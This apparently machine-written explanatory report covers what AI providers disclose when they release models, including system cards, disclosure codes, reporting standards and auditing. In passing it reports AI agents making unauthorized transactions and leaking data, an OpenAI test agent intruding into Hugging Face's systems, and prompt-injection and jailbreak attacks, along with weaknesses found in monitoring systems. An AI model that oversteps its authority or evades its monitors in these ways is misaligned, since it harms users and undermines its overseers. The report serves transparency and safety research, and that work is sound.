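# What AI providers should publish when they release a generative model: usage guidance and evidence for outside risk assessment

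## What providers publish at release, and for whom

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, sound or code in response to a request. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can draft a letter, explain a blood test or write software. Many now also work as agents, carrying out tasks on a computer by browsing, buying things and sending messages. A provider is the company or institute that develops and releases such a model. In a general release, the provider makes the model available to the public or to any paying customer. It may do this through an app, through a programming interface that other businesses build on, or by letting anyone download the weights, which are the numbers that make up the model.

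The documents that providers publish with a model are most of the information people outside the company have about it, because they did not see the training and saw little of the testing. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how much these documents should contain and who should see the information left out.

### The documents

The system card (some providers call it a model card or model report) describes a model's abilities, its limits, the provider's tests and the safeguards around it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has chapters on training data, on biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, on safeguards, and on threat modeling (who might misuse the model and how). The usage policy lists what customers may not do with the model. Developer documentation explains to programmers how to connect to the model, configure it and build precautions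 around it. Any of these documents can contain usage guidance, which covers the model's intended uses, uses to avoid, known weaknesses and precautions to take.

A safety framework is a policy that a provider applies to successive models. It states which severe risks the provider tests for, what results trigger action and what the action is. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes the usual parts: risk thresholds fixed in advance, protections promised at each threshold, and preparations to pause if the protections are not ready. A model's system card can then report which of the framework's levels the model reached. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown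 security flaws and new ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step.

Finally, a training-data summary is a public account of what the provider trained the model on. European Union law now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish one.

The oldest of these documents is the model card, which a group of researchers, most of them at Google, proposed in a 2018 preprint and presented at a conference in 2019. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes the original as a short, readable document on what a model is for and how to use it responsibly. Meta later argued for system cards, saying that risk arises in the whole product, including its data and interface, and not only in the model. The formats still vary. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, Google favors model cards, and Microsoft issues "Transparency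 Notes" for its Copilot products. Meta has a library of 22 cards for general readers, many of them about how Facebook and Instagram rank posts. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work at the software company Red Hat, warn that this variety will confuse buyers who want to compare products.

### Three readers and one risk

Ordinary users, downstream developers (the businesses and programmers who build products on someone else's model) and outside experts all read these documents, but they have different decisions to make. For example, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, could spend money or hand over data without its user's consent. This can happen because the model misjudges what the user wanted, or because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them.

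A person who lets an agent book a hotel needs to know that this can happen, whether the agent will ask before paying, and which accounts it shouldn't have access to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point page for the same model, has one sentence on prompt injection: Astra is "significantly more robust" to it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That helps a reader choose between the two models, but the page doesn't include how often attacks succeed or any advice on what to do about them.

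A business that builds a shopping assistant can reduce the risk because it writes the agent's instructions. For that business, the useful part of the system card is a table of results from simulated workplaces. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a "confirmation policy", a set of instructions on when the agent must pause and get the user's approval. The policy cut the rate of unauthorized transactions from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra and from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI made these tasks deliberately difficult, so the figures do not estimate everyday failure rates, but they do show developers where the policy helps. A developer still using Sol, the older model, has strong reason to include it. The policy did not reduce Astra's rate of data leaks (4.3% without it, 4.5% with it), so a developer with customer records to protect needs another safeguard, such as limiting which files the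 agent can open.

An outside expert wants to know whether OpenAI's claim is right and how much risk remains. The card reports two results on prompt injection that look very different. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of the indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems resist attack, tried 1,810 selected attacks and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

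Repeated attempts explain part of the gap. An attacker with a 0.21% chance of success per attempt has about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts. The rest of the gap presumably comes from harder attacks or a different setting, and an expert would need to see the attacks to tell. The expert would also ask whether the model was trained against the same attacker used to test it. OpenAI used an automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train Astra against prompt injection and to run the internal tests. In its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving forbidden help, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had generated no training data. An expert would want evidence that the prompt injection tests also included attacks from such an attacker.

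Comparing providers raises a similar problem. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 had the best result to date on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Ranking it against Astra would require evidence that both models faced the same attacks under the same conditions.

### Canada's voluntary code

Canada's government made an early attempt to define what these readers should receive. On September 27, 2023, it launched a voluntary code of conduct, effective immediately, for organizations that develop or run advanced generative AI systems (Government of Canada, *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct*, 2023).

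In the text of the code, the Government of Canada (2023) lists six outcomes that signatories agree to work toward:

- Accountability: organizations understand their role, manage risk and share information with one another.
- Safety: they assess risks and put protections in place before deployment.
- Fairness and equity: they assess and address effects on fairness throughout development and use.
- Transparency: "Sufficient information is published to allow consumers to make informed decisions", and experts can judge whether the risks have been dealt with adequately.
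- Human oversight and monitoring: they watch how people use a system after deployment and update it as risks appear.
- Validity and robustness: systems work as intended, resist cyberattack and behave in ways their makers understand.

Canada's voluntary code of conduct divides responsibility between developers, who build a system, and managers, who run it. The government's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* uses the example of a system that gives inaccurate health advice. The manager should notice the problem, adjust its own protections if it can, and tell the developer if the fault needs the developer's attention. The developer should then log the incident and update the system.

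A table in the code assigns 18 measures to these two groups. It separates duties for all advanced generative systems from duties for systems available for public use.

| Measure | All advanced systems | Systems for public use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Accountability** | | |
| Run a risk management framework | Developers, managers | Developers, managers |
| Share risk information with firms in complementary roles | Developers, managers | Developers, managers |
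| Use several lines of defense, including third-party audits before release | Neither | Developers |
| **Safety** | | |
| Assess foreseeable harms, including malicious use | Developers, managers | Developers, managers |
| Put proportionate protections in place | Developers | Developers |
| Give downstream developers and managers guidance on appropriate use | Developers | Developers |
| **Fairness and equity** | | |
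| Assess and curate training data | Developers | Developers |
| Test for biased output before release | Developers | Developers |
| **Transparency** | | |
| Publish capabilities and limitations | Neither | Developers |
| Offer a free, reliable way to detect generated content | Neither | Developers |
| Publish the types of training data and the measures taken against risks | Neither | Developers |
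| Label systems that people could mistake for humans | Managers | Managers |
| **Human oversight and monitoring** | | |
| Monitor for harmful uses after release | Managers | Managers |
| Keep a database of reported incidents | Developers | Developers |
| **Validity and robustness** | | |
| Test across many tasks and contexts | Developers | Developers |
| Attack the system to find weaknesses | Developers | Developers |
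| Assess and reduce cybersecurity risk | Developers | Developers, managers |
| Benchmark against recognized standards | Developers | Developers |

Twelve measures apply to every developer of an advanced system. Four more apply to developers whose systems are open to the public: publishing capabilities and limitations, describing the types of training data and the measures taken against risks, offering a way to detect generated content, and using several lines of defense, with third-party audits before release. The near-term focus for detection is on watermarks and similar methods for images, audio and video.

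These four measures fall well short of the transparency outcome. Every developer must test widely, attack its own system and benchmark it, but no measure requires it to publish the results. A developer of a public system must have it audited, but can keep the auditor's findings to itself. Very little would satisfy the measure on training data. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, lists public information from the internet, information obtained through partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate, which is strictly a description of types. An expert who read everything that a fully compliant developer published could learn that the tests and the audit took place, but could not judge whether the risks were dealt with.

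The code covers usage guidance separately, under safety. Every developer must make it available, but only to downstream developers and managers, so a provider could keep it behind a customer login. Under the code, ordinary users are entitled to the statement of capabilities and limitations, but not to instructions.

### Who signed

The list has 46 signatories. Six of them, including Intel and the bank CIBC, joined in March 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025). IBM and the Toronto company Cohere develop their own general-purpose language models. Many of the others mainly use, adapt or study such models. They include Mastercard, the telephone company TELUS, the research institutes Mila and Vector, and Quebec's self-regulating body for real estate brokers.

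OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Midjourney are not among the code's signatories. Yet the government's own FAQ gives OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Bard, Meta's Llama and Midjourney as good examples of the systems the code should cover.

Nichols (2026) reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that OpenAI and Anthropic both joined the Canadian government in November 2026 in supporting the Paris Call, a voluntary international declaration on AI safety and security. The government intended the code as a temporary measure until there were rules under the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but that bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

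### The White House commitments

The largest American providers have made voluntary commitments to the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among the first companies to do so, in July 2023, and a second group followed in September. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, commits companies to publishing a report with every significant new model within its scope. The report should cover the company's safety evaluations, limitations that affect appropriate use, societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. It should also state which uses are appropriate and which are not.

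For an expert reader, this is a better promise than Canada's because it covers results as well as descriptions. It is weaker in that it does not commit companies to describing training data, and it provides for testing by outside experts but not for an audit before release. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm. Companies need to publish them only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and each company decides what is responsible.

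Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful overall than the company's current best, so a company could release a less capable model to many millions of people without having to report on it. Providers sometimes publish more than the commitments require. OpenAI, for example, added an appendix on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the Astra card.

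A newer White House agreement relies much less on publication. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists internal controls, an independent external auditor to check that the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to review the auditors' reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, according to Agence France-Presse's *Tout savoir sur le code de bonne conduite* (2026). As these two reports describe them, none of these steps commits the companies to tell the public anything. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that the White House also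 announced no means of enforcement.

### Sufficient for which expert?

Canada's standard is enough information for experts to judge whether a provider has dealt with the risks, but how much is enough depends on who the expert is. A security researcher at a university has only a public account and whatever the provider has published. An outside assessor is a person or body independent of the provider who examines the model or the provider's claims about it. The assessor may have a contract, access to staff and a version of the model that no customer can use, and so may need only a page that shows where to look, even if that page is useless to the researcher.

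The evidence an expert needs also depends on the judgment they are making. To decide that Astra resists prompt injection better than its predecessor, the expert needs a fair comparison of the two models on the same attacks. The expert needs far more evidence to decide that a model which has reached the Critical level for cybersecurity is safe to sell, because they must then assess the safeguards, the likely attackers and the tests that the provider did not run.

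Outsiders can repeat some of OpenAI's tests of Astra, but not all of them. HealthBench, a set of test questions about health, is public, so outsiders can run it on Astra. Such checks are useful because published scores can be wrong. On September 22, 2026, nearly three weeks after release, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because of a misconfiguration in its earlier tests. But OpenAI ran many of its other safety tests on the model without the public product's safeguards. An outsider with an ordinary account cannot repeat those tests, however carefully OpenAI describes them.

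There are three main views on what providers should disclose and to whom. Some people want public evidence, detailed enough for any competent expert to check the provider's claims without asking permission. Others favor tiered disclosure, in which the public gets the least detail, downstream developers get more, and regulators and appointed assessors get the most. The UK government described a version of this in 2023, with different information going to governments, other developers, independent third parties and the public. A third group favors provider discretion, which lets the company withhold what it judges competitors could copy or attackers could use.

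## The case for public evidence that any expert can check

People who favor public evidence think a virologist at a university or a security engineer at another company should be able to test a provider's safety claims without a contract or an invitation.

One argument for public evidence is that more readers find more mistakes. Testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon is a young field with few settled methods, and a provider's own staff will miss things. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that outside researchers found in models already on the market. For example, researchers got around safeguards by writing in less common languages. They also found that customers could remove a model's safety training through the provider's fine-tuning service, which lets them train the model further on their own data.

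Public evidence also takes the choice of reviewer away from the provider. Longpre and colleagues point to the conflict of interest when a company selects its own auditors, and report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get into its access programs. A company that controls the evidence can also hide problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market.

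Finally, people want to compare models. Providers report how often attacks on their models succeed, but *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that these figures often differ because teams measured success differently, not because of the attacks themselves. A reader who has both teams' prompts and scoring rules can check whether the comparison is fair.

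It is enough for one competent person to find an error and be free to publish it, so not every reader has to rerun every test.

### The STREAM reporting standard

The STREAM standard, from August 2025, gives detailed guidance on how much providers should report about one kind of test, benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers. McCaslin and colleagues, who include staff of the evaluator METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, wrote the standard because many providers' reports left out basic details of method. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

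STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | What the provider should report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability and the threat that the test concerns; which scores would show that the ability is present or absent; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of questions; answer format and scoring; who wrote and checked the answer key; for human graders, who they were, how they graded and how often they agreed; for an automated grader, which model it was, how it graded and whether anyone checked its grades |
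| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact version tested; the safeguards switched on during testing; the methods used to get the model's best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores; the margin of error and number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | If people took the test, who they were, how they scored and under what conditions; if not, why not, and what else to compare the score with |
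| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk and the evidence for it; what results would have changed it; how performance may improve soon; how long staff had to consider the results before release; any disagreements |

Some criteria apply only to certain tests, so a typical test has to meet between 19 and 23 of them. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a whole point for meeting the fuller version. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny if it falls short of full credit on any criterion.

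A score on a biology test means little until readers know which threat the test is meant to measure, so the standard includes criteria on threat relevance. One of its sample answers describes a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make a dangerous pathogen. Readers can then judge whether a quiz on laboratory troubleshooting is a good test of that threat. The provider should also explain what the scores mean, preferably before running the test. In another sample answer, a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skills, while a higher score would be only weak evidence that it has them. A provider that doesn't set a threshold in advance could see a score of 62% and then set the threshold for danger at 65%.

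How a test is built and graded matters because the same percentage can describe very different performances. Someone who guesses on a multiple-choice test with five options will get about 20%, but will get almost nothing on a test with open questions. When OpenAI tested its o3 model, it replaced the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a published benchmark on laboratory protocols, with open ones. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but outsiders can't follow them without documentation. Grading also adds errors. A wrong answer key marks correct answers as wrong, and automated graders tend to give higher scores to models from their own family.

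Elicitation is the work testers do to get the best performance out of a model. A low score is hard to interpret unless the testers describe this work. The model may be unable to do the task, its safeguards may have made it refuse, or the testers may not have tried very hard. A criminal with a working jailbreak would get past the refusals, so readers need to know whether the testers tried to do the same.

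The criteria on interpretation cover how a provider gets from test scores to a decision. The provider should state which results would have led it to a different conclusion, and whether it recorded this beforehand. If no result could have changed the conclusion, the tests were not evidence for it. The provider should also say how long its staff had to consider the results, because in some past releases they had only hours or days. It should report disagreements within the team too, since these show outsiders where the evidence is weakest.

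STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A provider could earn full marks for honestly reporting a bad test, though readers could then see that the test was bad. The standard also doesn't fully cover studies in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help, which can reflect the real danger more closely than a set of test questions.

### A worked example: does the model beat the experts?

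Suppose a provider gives a model 100 questions about laboratory work. The model gets 62% right, experts get 55%, and the provider reports that its model outperforms experts. Assume for now that the experts' score is exact.

The 100 questions are a sample of those the provider could have asked, and a different 100 would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error, the usual measure of this variation, is √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 52% to 72%. The experts' 55% is inside that range, so the result does not show that the model beats the experts.

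With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points and the interval runs from about 59% to 65%. The experts' 55% is now outside the interval, so the result shows that the model beats the experts on this kind of question. With these two scores, a test needs about 185 questions to show this. Running the same 100 questions ten times averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but it can't replace asking 1,000 different questions because the test still covers only 100.

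A small test can also make a model look safer than it is. After 100 questions, the provider could truthfully write that it found no significant difference between the model and the experts. But the result is also consistent with a true score of 70%, which would put the model clearly ahead of the experts.

Suppose, then, that the provider did ask 1,000 questions, but its report omits other details that STREAM requires.

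**The number of attempts.** The testers may have let the model try each question five times and counted the question as correct if any answer was right. If the questions are equally hard and the attempts are independent, a model that answers correctly about 18% of the time will score 62% under this rule. Experts who scored 55% with one attempt per question would be far more accurate than the model.

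A model may do much better when it can search scientific databases. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the size of such effects with invented results for a single model. Under standard conditions, it scores 47.3%, with an interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. It scores 63.7%, with an interval of 58.9% to 68.5%, when it has extra scaffolding (software around the model that can, for example, split a task into steps), a larger allowance of time and text, and the best of five answers is counted. Experts score 55%, so the model is clearly worse than them under standard conditions and clearly better with the extra help. A provider could support either conclusion without stating anything false by publishing only one of the model's scores.

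The wording of the prompts can also change the score. In another invented result from the same source, the model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in a run whose prompt has a more academic tone. Without the prompts, an outsider can't repeat the test or tell whether a score of 62% is typical of the model or the result of one lucky phrasing.

"Experts" might mean senior virologists or graduate students from one laboratory. They may have had ten minutes or a day to answer, and may or may not have had internet access or a reason to try hard. Their specialty also matters. In STREAM's sample answer, microbiologists score 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens but 58.3% on questions about delivering them.

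The number of experts matters because their score is an estimate. In the same sample answer, the score for 15 experts has an interval of 51.7% to 72.3%, or about 10 points either way. If the experts in our example had a similar margin of error, a seven-point lead would not be convincing even with 1,000 questions.

### Evidence for other kinds of safety claim

In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, proposed a rule for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rule would apply when a paper argues that an advanced model is safe enough to release, below a danger threshold or adequately protected. A paper that reports a score on a general-knowledge test without drawing such a conclusion from it would be exempt.

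They describe five types of claim and the materials (they call them "artefacts") that a reader needs to check each one.

| Type of claim | Example | What a reader needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | The prompts, how the judging worked, the scoring rules and the model version |
| Effect of safety training | Training cut toxic answers by 80% | The training settings, the model that scored answers during training, the tests and the original model |
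| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no help with weapons above the threshold | The testing procedure, the threshold and the reasons for it, and what the tests covered |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | The jailbreaks, the written principles used in training, the scoring rules and a copy of the model |
| Overall risk | The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | What the evaluation covered, its methods, the raters' qualifications and the scoring criteria |

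Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most important claims usually come with the least evidence. Researchers who publish a result in image recognition often release their code and test set. A provider's conclusion about overall risk, which may decide whether a model goes on sale, often has no method that anyone can trace. This ranking is the group's own assessment, but it bears directly on Canada's standard, because a claim that a provider has dealt adequately with the risks is a conclusion about overall risk.

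Under the proposal, authors would list every safety claim in the paper, say which version of the model they tested and in what setting, and give a margin of error for every number. They would publish the materials unless that created a real risk, in which case a confidential panel would examine them. If panel review was also impossible, the authors would have to weaken the claim.

In an invented example, a paper reports that a model's refusals on a public set of dangerous prompts rose from 71% to 94%. Anyone can rerun that test. The paper also reports that the model stayed below a danger threshold on 2,400 internal prompts, which only the panel may see. Its third claim is that 90 days of monitoring "suggests no incident escalation". The evidence for this can't be shared even in confidence, so the claim may appear as background but not as a reason to release the model.

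The weakness is that a conference can only set rules for its own papers, and providers make many of their most important safety claims in system cards, which no conference reviews. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the prestige of peer review. That may be true for research papers, but it gives a company no reason to change its system cards. Still, an expert can use the table as a checklist for any document that makes a safety claim.

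### The right to test

A full description of a test is of limited use to people who aren't allowed to run it. A researcher checking whether a model refuses to help with a weapon has to ask it for that help, which looks the same as misuse and usually breaks the provider's usage policy.

Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most of the sensitive flaws in their models. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal, and some researchers feared lawsuits. The authors, many of whom do such research, describe colleagues who delayed studies, shared findings only within small groups or chose less sensitive topics. None of the seven top developers they examined offered comprehensive protection for outside research, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

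The proposed remedy is a "safe harbor", a company's promise not to punish people who test its models in good faith and follow agreed rules. The legal part is a promise not to sue them, and the technical part is a promise not to suspend their accounts. A company could let universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies, so that it doesn't pick its own critics, or it could offer a proper appeal to researchers whose accounts it has suspended.

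Companies may worry that attackers will pose as researchers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore limits the protection to researchers who disclose flaws responsibly, do not take or misuse sensitive information, and do not otherwise break the law. Companies can promise this protection by contract, without waiting for legislation. HackerOne (2026), which runs programs that pay people for finding security flaws, published a standard version of such a promise in January 2026. According to CyberScoop, it covers AI safety and unintended behavior as well as conventional security. It helps researchers only if the company whose model they are testing adopts it.

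US law adds little protection for outside researchers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, by disclose.io, which campaigns for the protection of security researchers, reviews ten state bills, four of them already law. As of August 2026, none had a safe harbor for good-faith security research that uses an advanced model, and neither did the federal FRONTIER Act as introduced in July. Several of the state bills mention "good faith", but they apply it to developers' statements or to employees who report wrongdoing. The US Justice Department tells prosecutors to decline hacking cases against good-faith security researchers, but researchers cannot rely on this policy in court, and it does not stop companies from suing them. An exemption in copyright law lets researchers bypass digital locks, but it is no defense under other laws.

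Researchers who find a flaw also have to report it to someone who can fix it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three accept anonymous reports, and nine allow the reporter to make the flaw public. Their forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Many of the AI researchers consulted for the study did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels existed. The study also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the same attack might work on several companies' models. A researcher who finds such an attack must therefore fill in a different form for each company.

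FLARE-AI is a single form for reporting AI flaws, with six required questions and up to 30 fields. It produces a standard report that the researcher can send to many developers, agencies and databases at once. Its designers consulted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others. It is too early to know whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes, and Longpre and colleagues still consider safe harbors essential.

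### What downloadable weights add

When a provider releases a model's weights, outsiders can run the model on their own computers, and the provider can't suspend them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, relied on this in July 2026 while investigating an intrusion into its systems, which turned out to be the work of an OpenAI test agent. Its staff first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. They finished the analysis with a downloadable model on their own machines, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*.

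Weights also allow deeper tests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access:

- **Black-box access:** testers send prompts and read the answers. They can find jailbreaks and dangerous abilities this way, but it is hard to be confident that they have found everything.
- **Grey-box access:** testers also see some of the model's internal data, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. This makes measurements less noisy.
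- **White-box access:** testers can examine all of the model's internal calculations and train it further. They can therefore look for abilities that the model has but does not show in its answers.

Anyone who downloads a model's full weights has white-box access to a copy that never changes. They can repeat a test on the same model later, which may not be possible with a model that a provider runs on its own servers, because the provider can update or withdraw it. Refusals are also easier to explain with downloaded weights, because an outsider using a commercial service often can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the request, as Longpre and colleagues noted in 2024.

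Weights don't come with the training data or the provider's test results, so outsiders still need the provider's documents. The main concern about releasing weights is in the headline of an October 2026 CBS News article, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, and a provider can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. McCaslin and colleagues treat this as a reason for especially careful reporting before a provider releases weights.

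### Cost, volume and leaked questions

Good tests are expensive, and critics of public evidence object to the cost, but a provider that has already run a test needs only to describe it. In STREAM's sample answer, 15 experts may each spend up to eight hours on a test at $200 an hour, or as much as $24,000 before bonuses, for one comparison on one benchmark. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to all of STREAM's criteria and found that many needed only a few sentences. They also supply a three-page template. A provider that can't afford a human comparison can get full credit by explaining why and offering another way to interpret the score. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that the NeurIPS proposal would take most authors a few minutes and those with safety claims perhaps several hours.

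Cost is a stronger argument against confidential review than against public evidence, because confidential review takes up experts' time and needs secure facilities. The NeurIPS pilot would handle at most five papers per conference.

Another worry is that system cards are already long, and a provider could bury a bad result under pages of method. STREAM's format partly addresses this. Providers must put everything in one document and explain how much each test contributed to their conclusion, but they need to give details common to several tests only once. An expert can then start with the evidence that mattered most. Ordinary users would still need a separate short page.

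The most serious of these objections concerns leaked questions. Providers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet. If a test's questions and answers are online, a later model may have seen them in training, in which case its score will partly reflect memory. Researchers call this contamination.

If a model has learned a test's contents beforehand, its score can overstate or understate the risk, depending on the test. A model that has memorized the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge looks more dangerous than it is, which may lead to unnecessary precautions. On a test of refusals, a model that has learned to refuse a published list of jailbreaks will score well even though new ones may still work, so it looks safer than it is.

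STREAM largely avoids the problem because it requires only one sample question and answer for each test, and the provider may black out the hazardous parts. If other details are too sensitive to publish, the provider can show them to an independent body, which adds a statement to the report. This protects the questions but prevents outside readers from rerunning the test, although they can still check the report's reasoning.

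The NeurIPS proposal carries a greater risk that later models will be trained on the test questions, because authors would publish their prompts by default. They could release substitute datasets instead. Testers could also publish half the questions and keep the other half secret. A later model that scores much higher on the published half was probably trained on it. Providers could help by reporting how much of a test appears in their training data, but Vishwarupe and colleagues note that no major developer did so adequately in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford assessment of what AI companies disclose.

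## The case for a public summary with details reserved for regulators and assessors

Publishing a test's questions can spoil the test, and some of the facts behind a safety claim are themselves dangerous or valuable. Supporters of tiered disclosure want providers to show those facts to a few trusted readers, who would check them and publish their conclusions.

Suppose a provider claims that its safeguards stop people from using a model to plan cyberattacks. An expert checking this would want to know which attacks still get through, how the filters work and what staff do when a filter raises an alarm. The same information would be useful to a criminal. The expert might also ask how much computing power went into training, which competitors would like to know. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives both reasons for not publishing everything: some safety information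 could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive.

Companies in other industries already show their financial records to accountants and let hired hackers attack their networks, under contracts that keep the details private. Investors then rely on the accountant's opinion without seeing the invoices. *Frontier AI Auditing* applies the comparison to AI and adds that many of the confidential details would mean little to readers without relevant expertise.

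Documents also cannot supply all the evidence needed to assess risk. Providers now use their own models as agents inside the company, and their ability to notice an agent misbehaving depends on live systems and the people who watch them. In March 2026, a staff member of the nonprofit evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. A longer system card would not have revealed those flaws, and publishing them before Anthropic had fixed them would have helped attackers.

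### Who receives what under the EU code

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, and a voluntary code of practice gives them a way to comply. The code's *Transparency Chapter* includes a Model Documentation Form, which covers what two annexes to the Act require. The form marks each item as intended for downstream developers, the AI Office (the European Commission's regulator for these models) or national authorities.

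| Type of information | What downstream developers receive | What authorities can also request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity and release | Provider, model name, release date, means of distribution, license | Nothing further |
| Use | Intended tasks, acceptable uses, suitable products, tools and software needed to connect the model | Nothing further |
| Design | General architecture, size, types of input and output and their maximum length | Detailed specifications, with the reasons and assumptions behind them |
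| Training process | Nothing | Methods, main decisions and the reasons for them, what the training aims to optimize |
| Data | Types, sources, methods of cleaning and filtering | Quantity and main characteristics, how the provider obtained and selected the data, checks for bias and unsuitable sources |
| Computing and energy | Nothing | Computing power, training time, energy use |

A public summary with details reserved for regulators and assessors gives each reader what they need for their job. A business that wants to summarize contracts needs to know how long a document the model can handle, but it doesn't need to know why the provider chose one training method over another.

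The public is not entitled to the information in either column. Signatories must publish contact details so that the AI Office and downstream developers can request information, but the code only encourages them to consider publishing more. Publishing the training-data summary is a separate duty.

Authorities receive the information reserved for them only on request. The AI Office must give the legal basis and purpose and ask only for items it strictly needs, and national authorities must go through the AI Office. Everyone who receives the information must keep it confidential and protect it from hackers. Downstream developers can ask for extra information if they need it to understand the model's abilities and limits. The provider normally has 14 days to answer and can still protect trade secrets. Providers keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release,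 so a regulator investigating an accident can see what the company had on file at the time.

For models that the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful ones, the provider sends the AI Office a fuller document without being asked. Under the code's separate chapter on safety and security, this Safety and Security Model Report is due by the time the provider releases the model, with a short extension in some cases. The report describes how the provider looked for severe risks, what its tests found and what safeguards it uses, and it includes samples of the model's answers during testing. The provider must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It attaches any reports by outside evaluators, or explains why there were none.

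Providers promise to publish a summary of this report only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and they can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. The summary should describe the test results and safeguards at a high level. An official in Brussels may therefore see the model's actual answers to a test, while a university virologist sees only a short description of it.

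Even a regulator who sees the details depends on the provider's judgment of what matters. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the code lists the stages of development at which providers owe information but lets them define what is relevant. In one example, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and counted its refusal of a dangerous task as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. That choice was cautious, and OpenAI disclosed it, but another provider could count refusals as failures, and the two companies' scores would then mean different things. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where providers make such choices, so that each provider has to state what it chose.

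### Frontier AI audits

Regulators are one kind of trusted reader, and private auditors could be another. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, sets out a plan for these auditors, some of them nonprofits, to use confidential information to check whether a provider's safety and security claims are true. They would also judge the provider's practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

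The audits would cover the whole company, because a model can do harm even if it is never sold. They would assess the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended model behavior, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

An auditor who spent a week with documents chosen by the company knows less than one who spent months inside it, and readers of an audit report need to know which they are relying on. The proposal therefore grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels:

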